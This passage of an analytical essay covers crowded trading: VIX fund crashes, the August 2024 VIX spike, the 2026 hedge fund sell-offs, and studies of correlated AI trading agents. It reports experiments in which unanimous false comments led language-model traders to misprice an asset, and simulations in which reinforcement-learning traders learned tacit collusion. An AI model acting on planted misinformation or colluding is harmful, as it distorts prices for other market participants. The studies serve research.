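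Credit Suisse had the right to terminate XIV after a fall of 80% and paid holders $5.99 a note. Even a complete reversal in futures would have helped holders little. If futures rise 96% and then return to their starting price, they fall by 49% on the way back. An inverse fund that began with $100 drops to $4 and recovers to about $6.

In Cohen Milstein's *Consol. Third Amended Complaint Set Capital v Credit Suisse* (2026), the investors' lawyers say that XIV would have been worth about $30.88 by 6 March 2018 if Credit Suisse had not terminated it. This is hard to believe. XIV's official value was still $5.99 on 15 February, so VIX futures would have had to fall by more than 80% in under three weeks.

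### Does it help to know the order in advance?

Supporters of sunshine trading in 1987 hoped that announcing a large order would attract traders to take the other side. This often seems to work for leveraged funds. O'Neill and Whaley (2023), in *Effects of nondiscretionary trading on futures prices*, found that VIX funds' mechanical orders predict late-day futures returns, but that the effect has shrunk as hedge funds have supplied more liquidity. Lenkey (2024) surveys the wider research in *The market impact of leveraged ETFs* and concludes that such funds generally have an insignificant effect on markets.

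February 2018 shows how advance knowledge of an order can backfire. A sunshine trade, which is announced in advance, has a fixed size, whereas a leveraged fund's order grows as the price moves. Traders who buy early therefore enlarge the order they plan to sell into. *Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (Zhao, 2026) models this and finds that traders who anticipate the funds' orders absorb them and steady the market if those orders have little effect on the price that determines them, but can profit by making the price overshoot if the effect is large.

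Zhao tests the model on funds that South Korea introduced in May 2026, which are designed to return a multiple of the daily return on Samsung Electronics or the chipmaker SK Hynix. The trades needed to maintain the multiples averaged 22% of all trading in SK Hynix and reached 50% on one day. After the launch, the two shares reversed about 75% of their first-day response to overnight American news by the next day's close. Other Korean shares showed no such reversal, and neither did these two before the launch. Zhao estimates that the feedback raised SK Hynix's annualised volatility from 100% to 137%, although this estimate depends more on the model than the reversal finding does.

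Korean regulators asked the funds to spread their trades through the day. In Zhao's simulations, this increases volatility because overnight news already determines most of the funds' order, and other traders can buy ahead of it as soon as the market opens.

### 5 August 2024: a fault in the gauge

The VIX made an even bigger jump on 5 August 2024, rising 180% to almost 66 before the US stock market opened. It had reached that level only in the financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic panic of March 2020. Japanese shares had just fallen 12% and investors were unwinding leveraged trades, so the markets were in real trouble. But the reading also illustrates that measurement error can cause an apparent change, as regime changes and the effects of trading can.

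Cboe calculates the VIX from option quotes, whether or not anyone trades at them. For each option it takes the midpoint between the bid, the highest price a buyer is offering, and the ask, the lowest price a seller will accept. Todorov and Vilkov (2024), in *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024*, give the example of a put with a bid of 5 cents, an ask of 15 and therefore a midpoint of 10. If both quotes rise by 5 cents, the midpoint becomes 15. If nervous dealers instead raise the bid to 10 and the ask to 30, the midpoint becomes 20.

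This matters most for puts that pay out only after a large fall in shares. They are cheap and thinly traded, so their bids can't fall far but their asks can rise a lot. The VIX also weights each option by the inverse square of its strike price, the price at which the holder may sell. A put with a strike 20% below the current index level therefore gets about 1.6 times the weight of one at the current level.

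Early that morning, the gap between bid and ask on some of these puts exceeded 80% of the midpoint, compared with around 25% on other days. Dealers had already sold large numbers of puts and seem to have widened their quotes to avoid selling many more. Todorov and Vilkov attribute about 86% of the spike to puts with strikes below the current index level. That share includes any genuine rise in the price of protection, and they do not estimate the effect of wider quotes alone. *Demystify the Surge in VIX*, a working paper by SEC staff, found that the calculation was also distorted because it included more of these puts than usual.

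Other measures of volatility moved much less. VIX futures stayed below 35, but they are an imperfect comparison because they cover the 30 days after they expire, so they would have risen less than the VIX if investors expected a brief panic. Options with strikes near the index level are a better comparison because they cover the same 30 days as the VIX, and their implied volatility also rose far less. Once regular trading began and quotes narrowed, the VIX dropped within hours and closed at about 39.

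VIX funds probably did not cause the August 2024 jump. Todorov and Vilkov found that inverse funds had smaller positions than in 2018 and that funds' combined rebalancing needs were smaller relative to the futures market. SVXY had survived the 2018 crash but now used a multiple of −0.5, according to ETF Central's *Shorting volatility via ETFs*. This change reduced L × (L − 1) from 2 to 0.75.

Cboe accepted that thin trading had played a part but defended the VIX reading of 66, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Spike Isn't That Surprising in Panicked Market* (2024). Mandy Xu of Cboe argued that the 4.5% fall in S&P 500 futures was equivalent to annualised volatility of 70, as Longport's *Cboe rebuts Sammers' doubts* reports. That conversion is right for a single day, but the VIX measures expected volatility over the next 30 days. A month with one 4.5% move and 20 moves of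 1% has annualised volatility of only about 22%. A VIX of 66 made sense only if investors expected moves of about 4% every day for a month, or were willing to pay far more than usual for protection.

### What the jumps implied about later volatility

Markets stabilised quickly in August 2024 and volatility receded, so the morning's reading was a very poor forecast. But a reading corrected for the fault would still have shown that something was wrong, since the day's closing level, based on much busier trading, was the highest in about four years.

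The 2018 jump was different because people actually traded VIX futures at the inflated prices and lost money on them. The funds' buying explains much of that evening's rise, but the calm of 2017 had also ended. *Volatility Strikes Back* (Antoshin, Cortes and colleagues, 2018), an International Monetary Fund analysis, describes another bout of turbulence in late March. One asset manager, in *Derivative market stress indicator protects our dynamic derivatives clients* (2018), put the actual volatility of US shares at about 24% over February and March, or daily moves of around 1.5%. That was well below the 2.3% a day implied by a VIX of 37, but twice what the manager considered normal outside recessions. An investor who correctly recognised the effect of the funds' buying on 5 February, and then bet on a return to the calm of 2017, would have been wrong for at least the next two months.

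## The crowded hedge fund sell-offs of 2025 and 2026

Unlike VIX funds, hedge funds keep their positions secret, so when many of them lose money together, outsiders have to judge whether the funds are pushing prices against one another or were wrong about the companies they bought. In the summer of 2025, quantitative stock funds lost money slowly over several weeks while heavily shorted, low-quality shares rallied. Because there was no crash, either crowding or an ordinary bad run could explain the losses.

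The losses of 2026 came faster. Most of the daily evidence comes from Goldman Sachs's prime brokerage business, which lends to hedge funds, holds their securities and handles many of their trades. Goldman sorts funds into stock pickers (who study individual companies), systematic funds (which follow statistical models) and multi-strategy funds (which divide their capital among many trading teams). According to *Global hedge funds hammered by AI selloff this week* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, Goldman told clients that the three groups had never all lost more than 0.8% on the same day between the pandemic and the end of 2025, but had done so three times so far in 2026.

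That count was out of date a week later. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer broadest daily losses since Covid as tech stocks tumble* reported that on 22 October all three groups lost more than 1%, for the first time since the pandemic.

| Date in 2026 | Stock pickers | Systematic funds | Multi-strategy funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February | over 0.8% | over 0.8% | over 0.8% |
| 28 July | over 0.8% | over 0.8% | over 0.8% |
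| 15 October | 0.9% | about 1% | about 1% |
| 22 October | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.9% |

By late June, Asia-focused stock pickers had gained more than 40% for the year, largely on makers of AI hardware such as SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics. They then lost an average of 18.6% in July up to the 28th, according to 金融界's *高盛：因AI概念股暴跌 亚洲股票对冲基金遭遇史上最大月度回撤* (2026), a Chinese report on Goldman's figures. Asian funds cut their positions on eight trading days in a row, and those with the most AI exposure lost the most. *Sämsta månaden på 20 år för hedgefonder* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that July was the worst month for hedge funds overall, relative to the S&P 500, in over 20 years. Systematic funds had an even worse day on 19 August than on 15 October, but the table leaves out 19 August because not all the other groups passed the threshold that day.

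Heavy selling resumed on 8 October. In five sessions, Goldman's clients sold as much AI stock as they had bought, net, since the start of 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*. South Korea's main index fell 8% on 15 October. The S&P 500 reflected little of this, as in August 2007, and had stayed within a narrow range for three months.

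### Favoured stocks down, shorted stocks up

By 10:30 on the morning of 15 October, the momentum factor, which buys recent winners and shorts recent losers, had fallen 3.4 standard deviations. The stocks hedge funds most commonly owned had fallen 1.8 standard deviations, and those they most commonly shorted had risen 1.2. 许 (2026) reports these Goldman figures in *今年第三次！对冲基金重现“疫情以来罕见同步暴跌”*, on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. Marco Laicini of Goldman's prime brokerage business took the combination as a typical sign that funds were broadly reducing their positions.

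As in 2007, when funds unwind together, they push down the stocks they own and push up the ones they have shorted. News alone would rarely do both. If funds own a chipmaker and have shorted a retailer, bad news about chips gives investors a reason to sell the chipmaker but no obvious reason to buy the retailer. Bad news about the economy should lower both stocks.

The rise in shorted stocks is therefore the informative part, and it was small. If returns follow a normal distribution, a rise of 1.2 standard deviations or more happens on about one day in nine. The rise could also have another cause, because investors who lose faith in AI may move some of their money into the unfashionable companies that hedge funds have shorted. Doubts about AI would be good news for any companies that funds had shorted because AI threatened their business.

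Records of the funds' trades are more useful here than prices, and they only partly fit a full unwind. On 15 October Goldman's clients sold long positions and bought back shorts, but the sales were larger, by three to one in Asia. On 22 October the reduction came entirely from sales of long positions, according to *对冲基金创纪录抛售后，高盛建议抄底* (李, 2026), yet heavily shorted stocks still hurt the funds that day. Somebody else must have been buying those stocks, either funds that use other brokers or investors moving out of AI.

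The timing is also puzzling. Goldman's clients closed about twice as many positions on Wednesday 14 October as on Thursday, but systematic funds gained 0.5% on Wednesday and did very badly on Thursday. Perhaps the stock pickers sold first, in shares that the models did not favour, and the selling then spread, but daily totals can't show whether this happened.

### Positions or fundamentals

Peter Callahan, a technology analyst at Goldman, described the July sell-off as a clearing out of positions. In October, he thought, investors also had real doubts about how quickly companies could finance their AI investment and for how long. A risk manager can try to wait for forced sellers to finish, but waiting doesn't help if prices fell because the companies are worth less.

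Bruno Schneller, whose firm Erlen Capital invests in hedge funds, put more weight on crowded positions and called the October losses "a classic, high-velocity unwind of a crowded trade". But he thought unexpectedly high US inflation had set it off. The inflation made further interest rate rises more likely, which hurts companies that borrow to build data centres. Tony Pasquariello, Goldman's head of hedge fund coverage, also named both causes, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds accelerate tech selling as Goldman questions AI trade*.

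Plenty of bad news supported Callahan's view. Yields on the bonds of CoreWeave, a data centre operator, passed 15% in the week of 15 October. The following week Meta raised the bottom of its forecast for 2026 capital spending to $135 billion, its free cash flow turned negative, and its shares fell 7% in a day.

On the other side, Louis Miller, a Goldman strategist, pointed out that forecasts of the largest cloud companies' earnings had not fallen since July. But earnings forecasts can hold steady while a company runs short of money to build with. If a company spends $10 billion on equipment that lasts five years, it typically deducts about $2 billion a year from its earnings, while its free cash flow falls by the full $10 billion at once.

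The two explanations are also compatible, because bad news can start a fall that funds then enlarge by selling. Suppose the news alone would have lowered AI shares by 4%, and that each 1% fall makes funds sell enough to lower prices by another 0.6 points. The total fall is 4 / (1 − 0.6) = 10%. None of it would have happened without the news, but selling by funds caused 6 of the 10 points. When the selling stops, prices should recover towards the 4% loss that the news alone would have caused.

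Even that might be too hopeful, because a company that pays for data centres by issuing shares and bonds finds it harder to do so when investors are selling both heavily. If funds' selling raises the cost of finance enough to make companies cancel projects, it has damaged the fundamentals, much as Soros describes. The 2026 evidence is too thin to show how far this happened, and many of CoreWeave's bondholders were probably not the funds selling its shares.

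### What prices did afterwards

Most of the 2007 losses reversed in one day, but the 2026 recovery was partial and brief. Asia-focused stock pickers were up 16.7% for the year on 15 October, after losing 6.8% that month, which implies they were up about 25% at the end of September. By then they had regained perhaps a third of their summer losses, but they lost those gains again in the first two weeks of October. Fund returns are an imperfect guide to prices, since a fund that has sold misses part of any recovery. But Goldman's basket of volatile momentum stocks also fell back. By late October it was about 43% below its June high and near its July low.

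In 2026, Goldman's momentum basket lost all of its rebound from a low in March, and fell a further 15.4% in the month after an apparent bottom in July. Its past behaviour had suggested a recovery, with a median gain of 16.4% in the three months after earlier falls of 10%.

The sell-off worsened in November. On the 5th, the Nasdaq 100 index of large, mostly technology companies fell 6.4%, its biggest one-day fall since March 2020, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends*. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*, citing JPMorgan data, reports that Nvidia fell 23% and hedge funds lost more than 3% in the week ending on the 20th. The S&P 500 then recovered some of the month's losses in its best week since April 2025, and Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds return to buying US equities after month-long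 selloff* reports that funds were buying US shares again.

Losses that last for weeks fit Callahan's account of October better than they fit a pure unwind. But a reversal test only works once the trades have stopped, and these trades had not stopped. Volatility-control funds, which hold fewer shares when prices become more volatile, had sold about $400 billion of shares since mid-October, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*. Goldman's hedge fund clients sold about $20 billion of technology shares over two weeks in October. The late-November rebound is also hard to interpret, because funds were buying at the time and may have helped to lift prices.

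Taiwan offers a slightly better test because Goldman had measured the crowding there in advance. By mid-October hedge funds had already cut their Korean holdings to a fairly low level for the year, but their Taiwanese holdings were larger than they had been about 99% of the time over the previous five years. If crowding mattered, Taiwan's market should have fallen more than Korea's. In the week ending 20 November, Taiwan's main index fell 17.5% and Korea's fell 8%. But Taiwan's largest company makes Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia's collapse that week could have produced the same gap.

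### Once-in-five-years days

After 15 October, Laicini argued that three "once in five years" events in ten months meant hedge funds' value-at-risk models were systematically underestimating extreme losses. Value at risk, which funds usually estimate from past prices, is the loss a fund expects to exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in a hundred.

The arithmetic supports part of the claim. If such days arrive independently, once every five years on average, the chance of three or more in ten months is about 1 in 1,500. The once-in-five-years label may have been wrong from the start, since the calm years after the pandemic are a short baseline. Even if the true rate were one every two years, the chance of seeing none between the pandemic and the end of 2025 would be about 6%, but the chance of three or more in ten months would still be just under 1%.

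Systematic funds' loss on 15 October was 3.7 standard deviations. If returns were normally distributed with constant volatility, a loss that large would occur about once in 37 years of trading. These funds had a worse day less than two months earlier, so those assumptions were clearly wrong for 2026.

It's harder to show that joint selling was what the models missed. Suppose each of the three groups loses more than 0.8% on 1% of days. If their losses are independent, all three will lose that much on the same day about once in 4,000 years, but if their bad days always coincide, it will happen two or three times a year. A model that estimates each group's losses correctly can therefore still be badly wrong about how often all three lose together. But groups that own the same shares will lose together whenever bad news hits those shares, even if none of them sells. The number of shared bad days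 is therefore evidence that the groups' holdings overlap, and only the records of sales show that the funds also pushed prices down.

The count is less impressive for two other reasons. Goldman reported the 0.8% threshold after the October losses, and a different threshold might have made 2026 look less unusual. Wallstreetcn reported that stock pickers lost only 0.5% on 15 October, which would have removed that day from the list. The threshold is also not adjusted for leverage. Multi-strategy funds' stock portfolios had leverage of 4.5 and lost about 1.2% that day, or roughly 27 cents for every $100 of positions. A fund that had raised its leverage since 2021 would cross the threshold more often even if the market had not changed.

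Not every fund was in the same trade. The largest October loss was 33%, at Value Aligned Research Advisors, which focuses on AI, but Citadel's main fund gained 1.7% and D. E. Shaw's gained 0.7%. Schneller's remark that much of the industry was trading the same theme fits the averages better than it does these two very large firms.

### What supervisors and prime brokers can see

Large hedge fund managers report their borrowing and their exposure to broad types of asset to the SEC on the confidential Form PF, up to 60 days after each quarter ends. They also publish most of their holdings of US-listed shares, but not their shorts, within 45 days. On 15 October 2026, the latest complete set of each report therefore ran only to 30 June, before the July sell-off began.

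Rules adopted in 2023 require a large hedge fund to report within 72 hours if it loses about 20% of its value in ten business days. That may reveal a single fund in serious trouble. But stock-picking funds lost 2.9% on average in the week to 15 October, and hundreds of funds could lose that much by selling the same shares without any of them having to report it.

Form PF helps supervisors add up leverage, but it doesn't include the full list of positions they would need to measure overlap stock by stock. For US shares, they can examine orders and trades after the event in the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database the SEC ordered after the flash crash. The database doesn't cover trading in Seoul or Taipei, where some of the worst losses occurred, or show directly which fund is behind a private derivative contract with a bank.

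*Hedge Funds Return to Buying U.S. Stocks* (2026) notes that prime brokers see positions every day, but only those of their own clients. A large fund usually has several prime brokers, so what looks like a dangerous bet on one broker's books may be half of a hedged trade, or a small part of a much larger bet. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, its banks lost more than $10 billion in total, partly because each knew little about Archegos's positions at the others.

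The brokers' totals also leave out sellers that aren't hedge funds. In Korea, for example, leveraged funds tied to Samsung and SK Hynix also sell after those shares fall. A broker that sees hedge funds selling on the same day may blame the hedge funds for too much of the decline.

A fund can reduce its risk while raising its leverage. A fund with $100 of capital, $190 of long positions and $120 of shorts, which is close to the average for Goldman's clients in October, has leverage of 3.1 and net exposure (longs minus shorts) of $70. If it shorts another $20 of an index fund as protection, its net exposure falls to $50, but its leverage rises to 3.3 and it has more positions to close in an unwind. Goldman's clients added a lot of such shorts in November, after five weeks of cutting positions.

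Different brokers can give different impressions of the same market. In November, Goldman found funds' net exposure close to its lowest since before the pandemic, while JPMorgan's analysts warned that positions were still above the levels usually seen when investors give up and sell. Both banks send such findings to clients who hold those positions. A manager who read in mid-October that Taiwan was the most crowded trade left had a good reason to sell before other readers did.

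## Do AI trading systems make the same trades?

Goldman's figures sort hedge funds by how they pick stocks, not by which models they run, so they can't show whether AI systems contributed to the losses of 2026. Even a full list of the funds' models wouldn't be enough, because different models can make the same trades. *Penalize the Common Trade* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical funds whose teams work separately. One uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and the other combines several smaller models. Both systems use similar prices and company filings and learn to minimise similar errors. If both buy the same assets after good news and sell them after losses, their combined trades move prices.

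### Similar models and similar trades

Trading models that share data can make the same trade. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) simulates a stock market in which language models place the orders. In one example, a model in the role of a speculator is given an expected dividend of $1.40 and an interest rate of 5%. It divides the dividend by the interest rate to value the share at $28, then offers to sell at $29.50 because the last price was $29. Any other model that applies the same textbook formula to the same numbers will also get $28.

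Shared objectives have a similar effect. If two funds train different models to stay under the same volatility limit, both will sell when volatility jumps. Firms may also make similar trades because they adapt the same base model, a large general-purpose system, for their own use. Lopez-Lira warns that agents with similar base models may respond alike to particular market conditions and amplify instability.

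It can be hard to tell from outside that agents share a model. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026), trading agents from four families delegated research to assistants that ran on the same few models. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 60% of the assistants' roughly 35,600 recorded responses. Much of the research behind the agents' opinions therefore came from one model, though someone who looked only at the four families would expect those opinions to be fairly independent.

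The same model can also make different trades. In Lopez-Lira's market, a few sentences of instructions turn one language model into a value investor, a momentum trader or a market maker, and it keeps to its role even when it loses money. *TrustTrade* (2026) found that agents facing identical market conditions often made different trades, depending on their design, their information sources and how much reasoning they did. A count of models can therefore overstate or understate the number of independent traders. The effect on prices depends on how much the trades overlap.

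### Why each fund takes too much of a shared bet

Benhamou and colleagues study this overlap with a small game. N funds see the same signal s, and each chooses a position. If Q is the total of their positions, the return is

r = θs − λQ + ε,

where θs is the return the signal predicts before anyone trades, λ is the price impact of each unit of position, and ε is the effect of other news. In the earlier single-fund illustration, buying raised the return that the fund recorded. Here it lowers the return, because the funds pay more to get in and so have less left to gain.

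A fund that is deciding whether to buy more considers its own risk and the higher price it will pay. It ignores the higher price that everyone else will pay. If every fund does what is best for itself given what the others do, each takes a position of

θs / (h + L(N + 1)).

Here h is the cost a fund attaches to risk, and L is λ plus an allowance for losses in a forced sale. The funds would do best as a group if each took only

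θs / (h + 2LN).

With ten funds, θs = 1, h = 1 and L = 0.1, the first formula gives 1 / 2.1 = 0.476 and the second gives 1 / 3 = 0.333. Suppose all ten start at 0.333. A fund that adds 0.01 to its position gains about 0.003 and costs the other nine a total of about 0.003. Every fund has a reason to keep adding until all ten reach 0.476, where their combined benefit, after allowing for risk, is about 18% lower than at 0.333.

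As the number of funds grows, each fund's excess shrinks, but their total position approaches twice the joint optimum. Benhamou and colleagues show that charging each fund a toll of L times its own position times everyone else's combined position would remove the excess. Setting that toll would require knowing everyone's positions.

The game doesn't depend on AI, since ten human managers who read the same newsletter would make the same mistake, much as the funds before August 2007 each had reason to raise their leverage. AI makes the problem worse only if it increases the amount of money traded on the same signal.

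### When funds learn from returns they have moved

The game becomes unstable if funds also respond strongly enough to recent returns. Suppose each fund adds g units to its position for every percentage point of unexpected return in the previous period. The extra buying lowers the next return, so a surprise of one point is followed by a move of

−λ × N × g

points. The surprises die out if λ × N × g is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

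If λ = 0.1 and g = 0.5, the product for ten funds is 0.5. A surprise gain of 1 point leads to a return 0.5 points below normal, then one 0.25 points above, and the effect soon dies out. With 25 funds the product is 1.25, and the same surprise leads to swings of 1.25, 1.56 and 1.95 points. No fund has changed its model, and testing any one model on past data from the calmer market would have revealed no problem.

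The single-fund illustration had the same limit of 1, but its errors all went in one direction, while these alternate between gains and losses. Benhamou and colleagues also calculate the effect of adding to the funds' allocation rule a penalty c on their combined position. The penalty divides the product by 1 + cN, so a c just above 0.01 would steady the 25 funds.

I would not try to calculate this threshold for a real market. The equation applies price impact to the whole position in every period, as if the funds sold everything and bought it back each time. A fund that keeps its shares doesn't push their price up again. The result is more useful as a list of what to measure. Outsiders mostly don't know two of the items on it, how many funds share a signal and how strongly those funds react to returns.

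### A test on ten exchange-traded funds

Benhamou and colleagues also tested a simple way to avoid crowded trades using only public prices. The test used ten exchange-traded funds that hold assets such as shares, bonds, property and gold, and involved no AI model or AI-run funds. Each week, the basic momentum strategy held the three funds with the best returns over the previous year. The adjusted strategy gave lower scores to funds that took a large part in the main common price movement over the previous two years.

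From January 2012 to July 2026, the adjustment reduced the maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak to a later low) from 23.6% to 14.1%. It also reduced the annual return from 9.2% to 8.0%, and the return per unit of risk barely changed. Taking less risk overall accounts for only part of the smaller drawdown, because a scaled-down momentum strategy with about the same volatility still had a maximum drawdown of 19.9%.

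The improvement of 9.5 percentage points has a 95% interval from −3.3 to 18.4, so the adjustment may have done nothing or made the worst loss slightly larger. A maximum drawdown depends on one bad stretch, and even 14 years of data contain few of those. Benhamou and colleagues also chose the penalty's strength while developing the method. A penalty two-thirds stronger gave a drawdown of 20.3%, and without the gold fund, the adjustment made the drawdown slightly worse.

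Even a precise result would not have shown that AI systems were crowding into the same trades, because changes in interest rates or the economic outlook can also make many asset prices move together. Benhamou and colleagues therefore hold that prices alone can't identify AI crowding. They would want dated records of which funds used which models, matched to the funds' holdings or orders, and evidence that trading in the shared direction moves prices more than similar trading elsewhere. If funds that don't use AI overlap just as much, AI doesn't explain the overlap.

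All six researchers work for Ai For Alpha, an AI investment firm, so they have a commercial interest in methods that make such portfolios safer. But they acknowledge the uncertainty, and they published the results for the penalties that worked less well.

### Language models in herding experiments

Researchers can avoid having to identify who uses AI by running their own markets. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment that other economists had run with 32 finance professionals, but replaced the professionals with four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader can see all earlier trades and receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Traders herd if they follow the earlier trades regardless of their own signal.

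Across versions of the experiment, the language models followed their own signals in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They ignored their signals and reacted to the trading history or price in 0–9% of decisions, compared with around 20% for the professionals. When the models did this, they traded against the crowd.

This was partly a mistake. With a bad signal and no other information, the asset is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average. In one session the price had fallen to 15.52 after four sales in a row, which suggested that other traders had received bad signals too. An agent decided to buy even on a bad signal, reasoning that 30 was more than 15.52. It ignored what the four sales implied about the asset's value.

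A firm that used these models for trading would probably try to correct such mistakes. Hansen and Lee simulated such a correction by telling the models when following the crowd was the best choice. With this guidance, in the version where it was uncertain whether there was any news, following the crowd was optimal in about 82% of decisions, and the models did it in 47%. Their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the experiment's currency. The low rate of herding therefore applies to models that nobody has tuned for profit.

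Traders can also end up on the same side without herding. The experiment gave each trader a separate signal, so those who relied on their own information often disagreed. If trading agents all read the same news, relying on their own information will lead them to the same trade. In one round, every agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to trade on a bad signal because the price was exactly 30. They all made the same error about the earlier sales without copying one another. A measure of imitation would miss this error, which kept all of them from selling.

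Results from other experiments conflict on how stable such markets are. In the laboratory markets of *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models tended to keep prices near fundamental value. But the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) lists simulations in which optimistic beliefs spread between agents, inflating bubbles. It also lists a study in which models copied analysts' ratings from the text they read. Many real systems would share inputs such as analysts' ratings.

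### What happens when the shared information is wrong

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of shared inputs. The team included Andrew Lo, who co-wrote the main studies of the August 2007 losses. The researchers gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios and compared their trades. Two models should both buy when a share is clearly cheap, so the team first removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and value. They then measured how closely what remained matched across models.

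The match was closer between more capable models. Whether the same company had made both models had no significant effect. This matters for the obvious remedy of using models from different suppliers. If two models' remainders have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the average of N such models has variance

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues found a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a lower limit of 0.010 for the average of any number of models. The average of a very large group was therefore only about as reliable as the average of two independent models.

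The link with capability is less certain than the reported significance suggests. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model could affect six of them. Weaker models may also give more erratic answers, which would lower their correlation with every other model. The remainders also include sensible reactions to recent price trends or analysts' views, which good models might well share.

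Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market with traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90, and the language models received an estimate of it. The models all traded alike, but as they replaced the random traders, prices followed the true value more closely because the models' shared view was correct.

In another version, every agent also read eight comments each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. An agent that sees an estimated value of $120 and a price of $100 will put the value below $100 if it believes the comments, and so sell a share that is actually underpriced. When only language models traded, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level with only random traders. The proportion of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from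 100% to between 42% and 68%, depending on the model.

The test was harsh because the comments were unanimous, never stopped, and told the agents to trade on the lower value. The simulation also had no human comparison group, and people might have believed the comments too. But it shows that similar traders can steady prices or distort them, depending on the information they share. A firm that tests its agents only with accurate data will see them improve the market, but won't see how they can distort prices.

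### Traders that learn to hold back

Crowded funds harm one another by trading too much, but some simulated traders have learned to trade less than they would if they competed. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. In each of many periods, two of these programs are told what a new, short-lived asset is worth and trade it against a market maker and people who trade at random. Each program records how much profit each order size has brought in each situation, tries other sizes at random, and gradually settles on the best. The programs can't communicate, and each is rewarded only for its own profit.

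Across 1,000 simulated sessions with little random trading, the programs earned about 10% more than competing traders would. On a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a perfect cartel, their profits averaged about 0.75.

The formulas for competition and for a cartel match Benhamou and colleagues' two formulas if the cost of risk is zero. With two traders and θs = L = 1, each competitor takes a position of 1/3 and each cartel member takes 1/4. A competitor earns 1/3 × (1 − 2/3) = 0.111, and a cartel member earns 1/4 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.125, which is 12.5% more. Three-quarters of that gain is a little over 9%, close to the simulated result.

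The joint optimum in the crowding game is therefore best for the funds but not necessarily for anyone else. In simulations by Dou and colleagues, more collusion made prices less informative and the market less liquid. A toll on shared bets might make a joint exit less dangerous, but it could also push funds towards the positions a cartel would choose. A supervisor would have to decide whether joint exits or collusion is the greater danger.

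The programs limited their trading for different reasons in different markets. In markets with little random trading, the last price indicated whether the other program had traded heavily. If the price had moved too far, both programs traded aggressively for about two periods and then returned to smaller orders. When the researchers hid the last price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

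With a lot of random trading, the programs stayed cautious because of a flaw in how they learned. Each program's choices decide which data it collects. If a large order loses money through bad luck, the program gives that order size a low score and seldom tries it again, so it never collects the data that would correct the score. If a large order makes money through good luck, the program repeats it, and later results correct the score. Over time, large orders end up with scores that are too low.

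Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the researchers themselves deny any agreement or intent. This is a fair complaint about the word, especially where the programs hold back because of faulty learning, but it doesn't affect the findings about profits and prices.

A bigger question is whether the result would occur outside the simulation. The programs' behavior took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to stabilize, and training them for that long with real money would be impractical and very expensive. However, Dou and colleagues point out that firms usually train such systems in simulated markets first. Real competitors also change their methods over time, and many trade on uncertain information rather than an asset's exact value. The experiments show that programs can reach this outcome without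 anyone intending it, but not that any have done so in a real market.

### Evidence from live markets

AI systems trade in real markets. Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. Alpha Arena, a public contest, gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade. Such small accounts can show whether the models choose similar trades, but they have little effect on most prices.

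*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers more agents, following two fleets over six months. But a record from two fleets can't show how much their trades overlap with those of other systems. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by AI agents, although these measures have existed for decades. Nearly all the records it reviewed came from within one firm's system or from a simulated market.

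There is some indirect evidence of shared errors. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examined live trading calls from language models and found that they tended to err in the same direction, towards optimism. It also cites a study which found that orders for shares in hard-to-understand companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's public launch. Many investors may have been using the same chatbot to interpret difficult company reports, so AI advice could be causing crowding even without automated trading. But other things changed in the market after the launch, and one-sided orders don't show what the investors had read.

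Official bodies are still working out what to measure. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, named correlated markets as a possible danger of AI. Its 2025 report, *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector*, reviews how FSB members track the use of AI and suggests indicators and ways to fill gaps in the data. The report's case study covers financial firms' reliance on a few important AI suppliers and how easily the firms could replace them.

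In June 2026, the FSB followed this with draft guidance on adopting AI. Better Markets, an advocacy group, responded that the draft treats herding mainly as a by-product of shared suppliers, and asked the FSB to treat similar models and strategies as a major risk in their own right. The findings of Ross and colleagues support that request, since models from different companies could be as closely correlated as models from one company.

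Concentration among suppliers is a poor measure of crowding, because funds may use the same rented model for opposite strategies or hold almost the same shares despite having different suppliers. It is still worth measuring, because an outage at one supplier could halt many firms at once.

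## Measuring the price effect of one's own and others' trades

To find out how far its order moved a price, a fund has to compare the price it saw with the price there would have been without the order, which nobody ever sees. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, call the missing half the "market-without-me" and split every price change in two:

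observed change = change without the fund's order + impact of the order.

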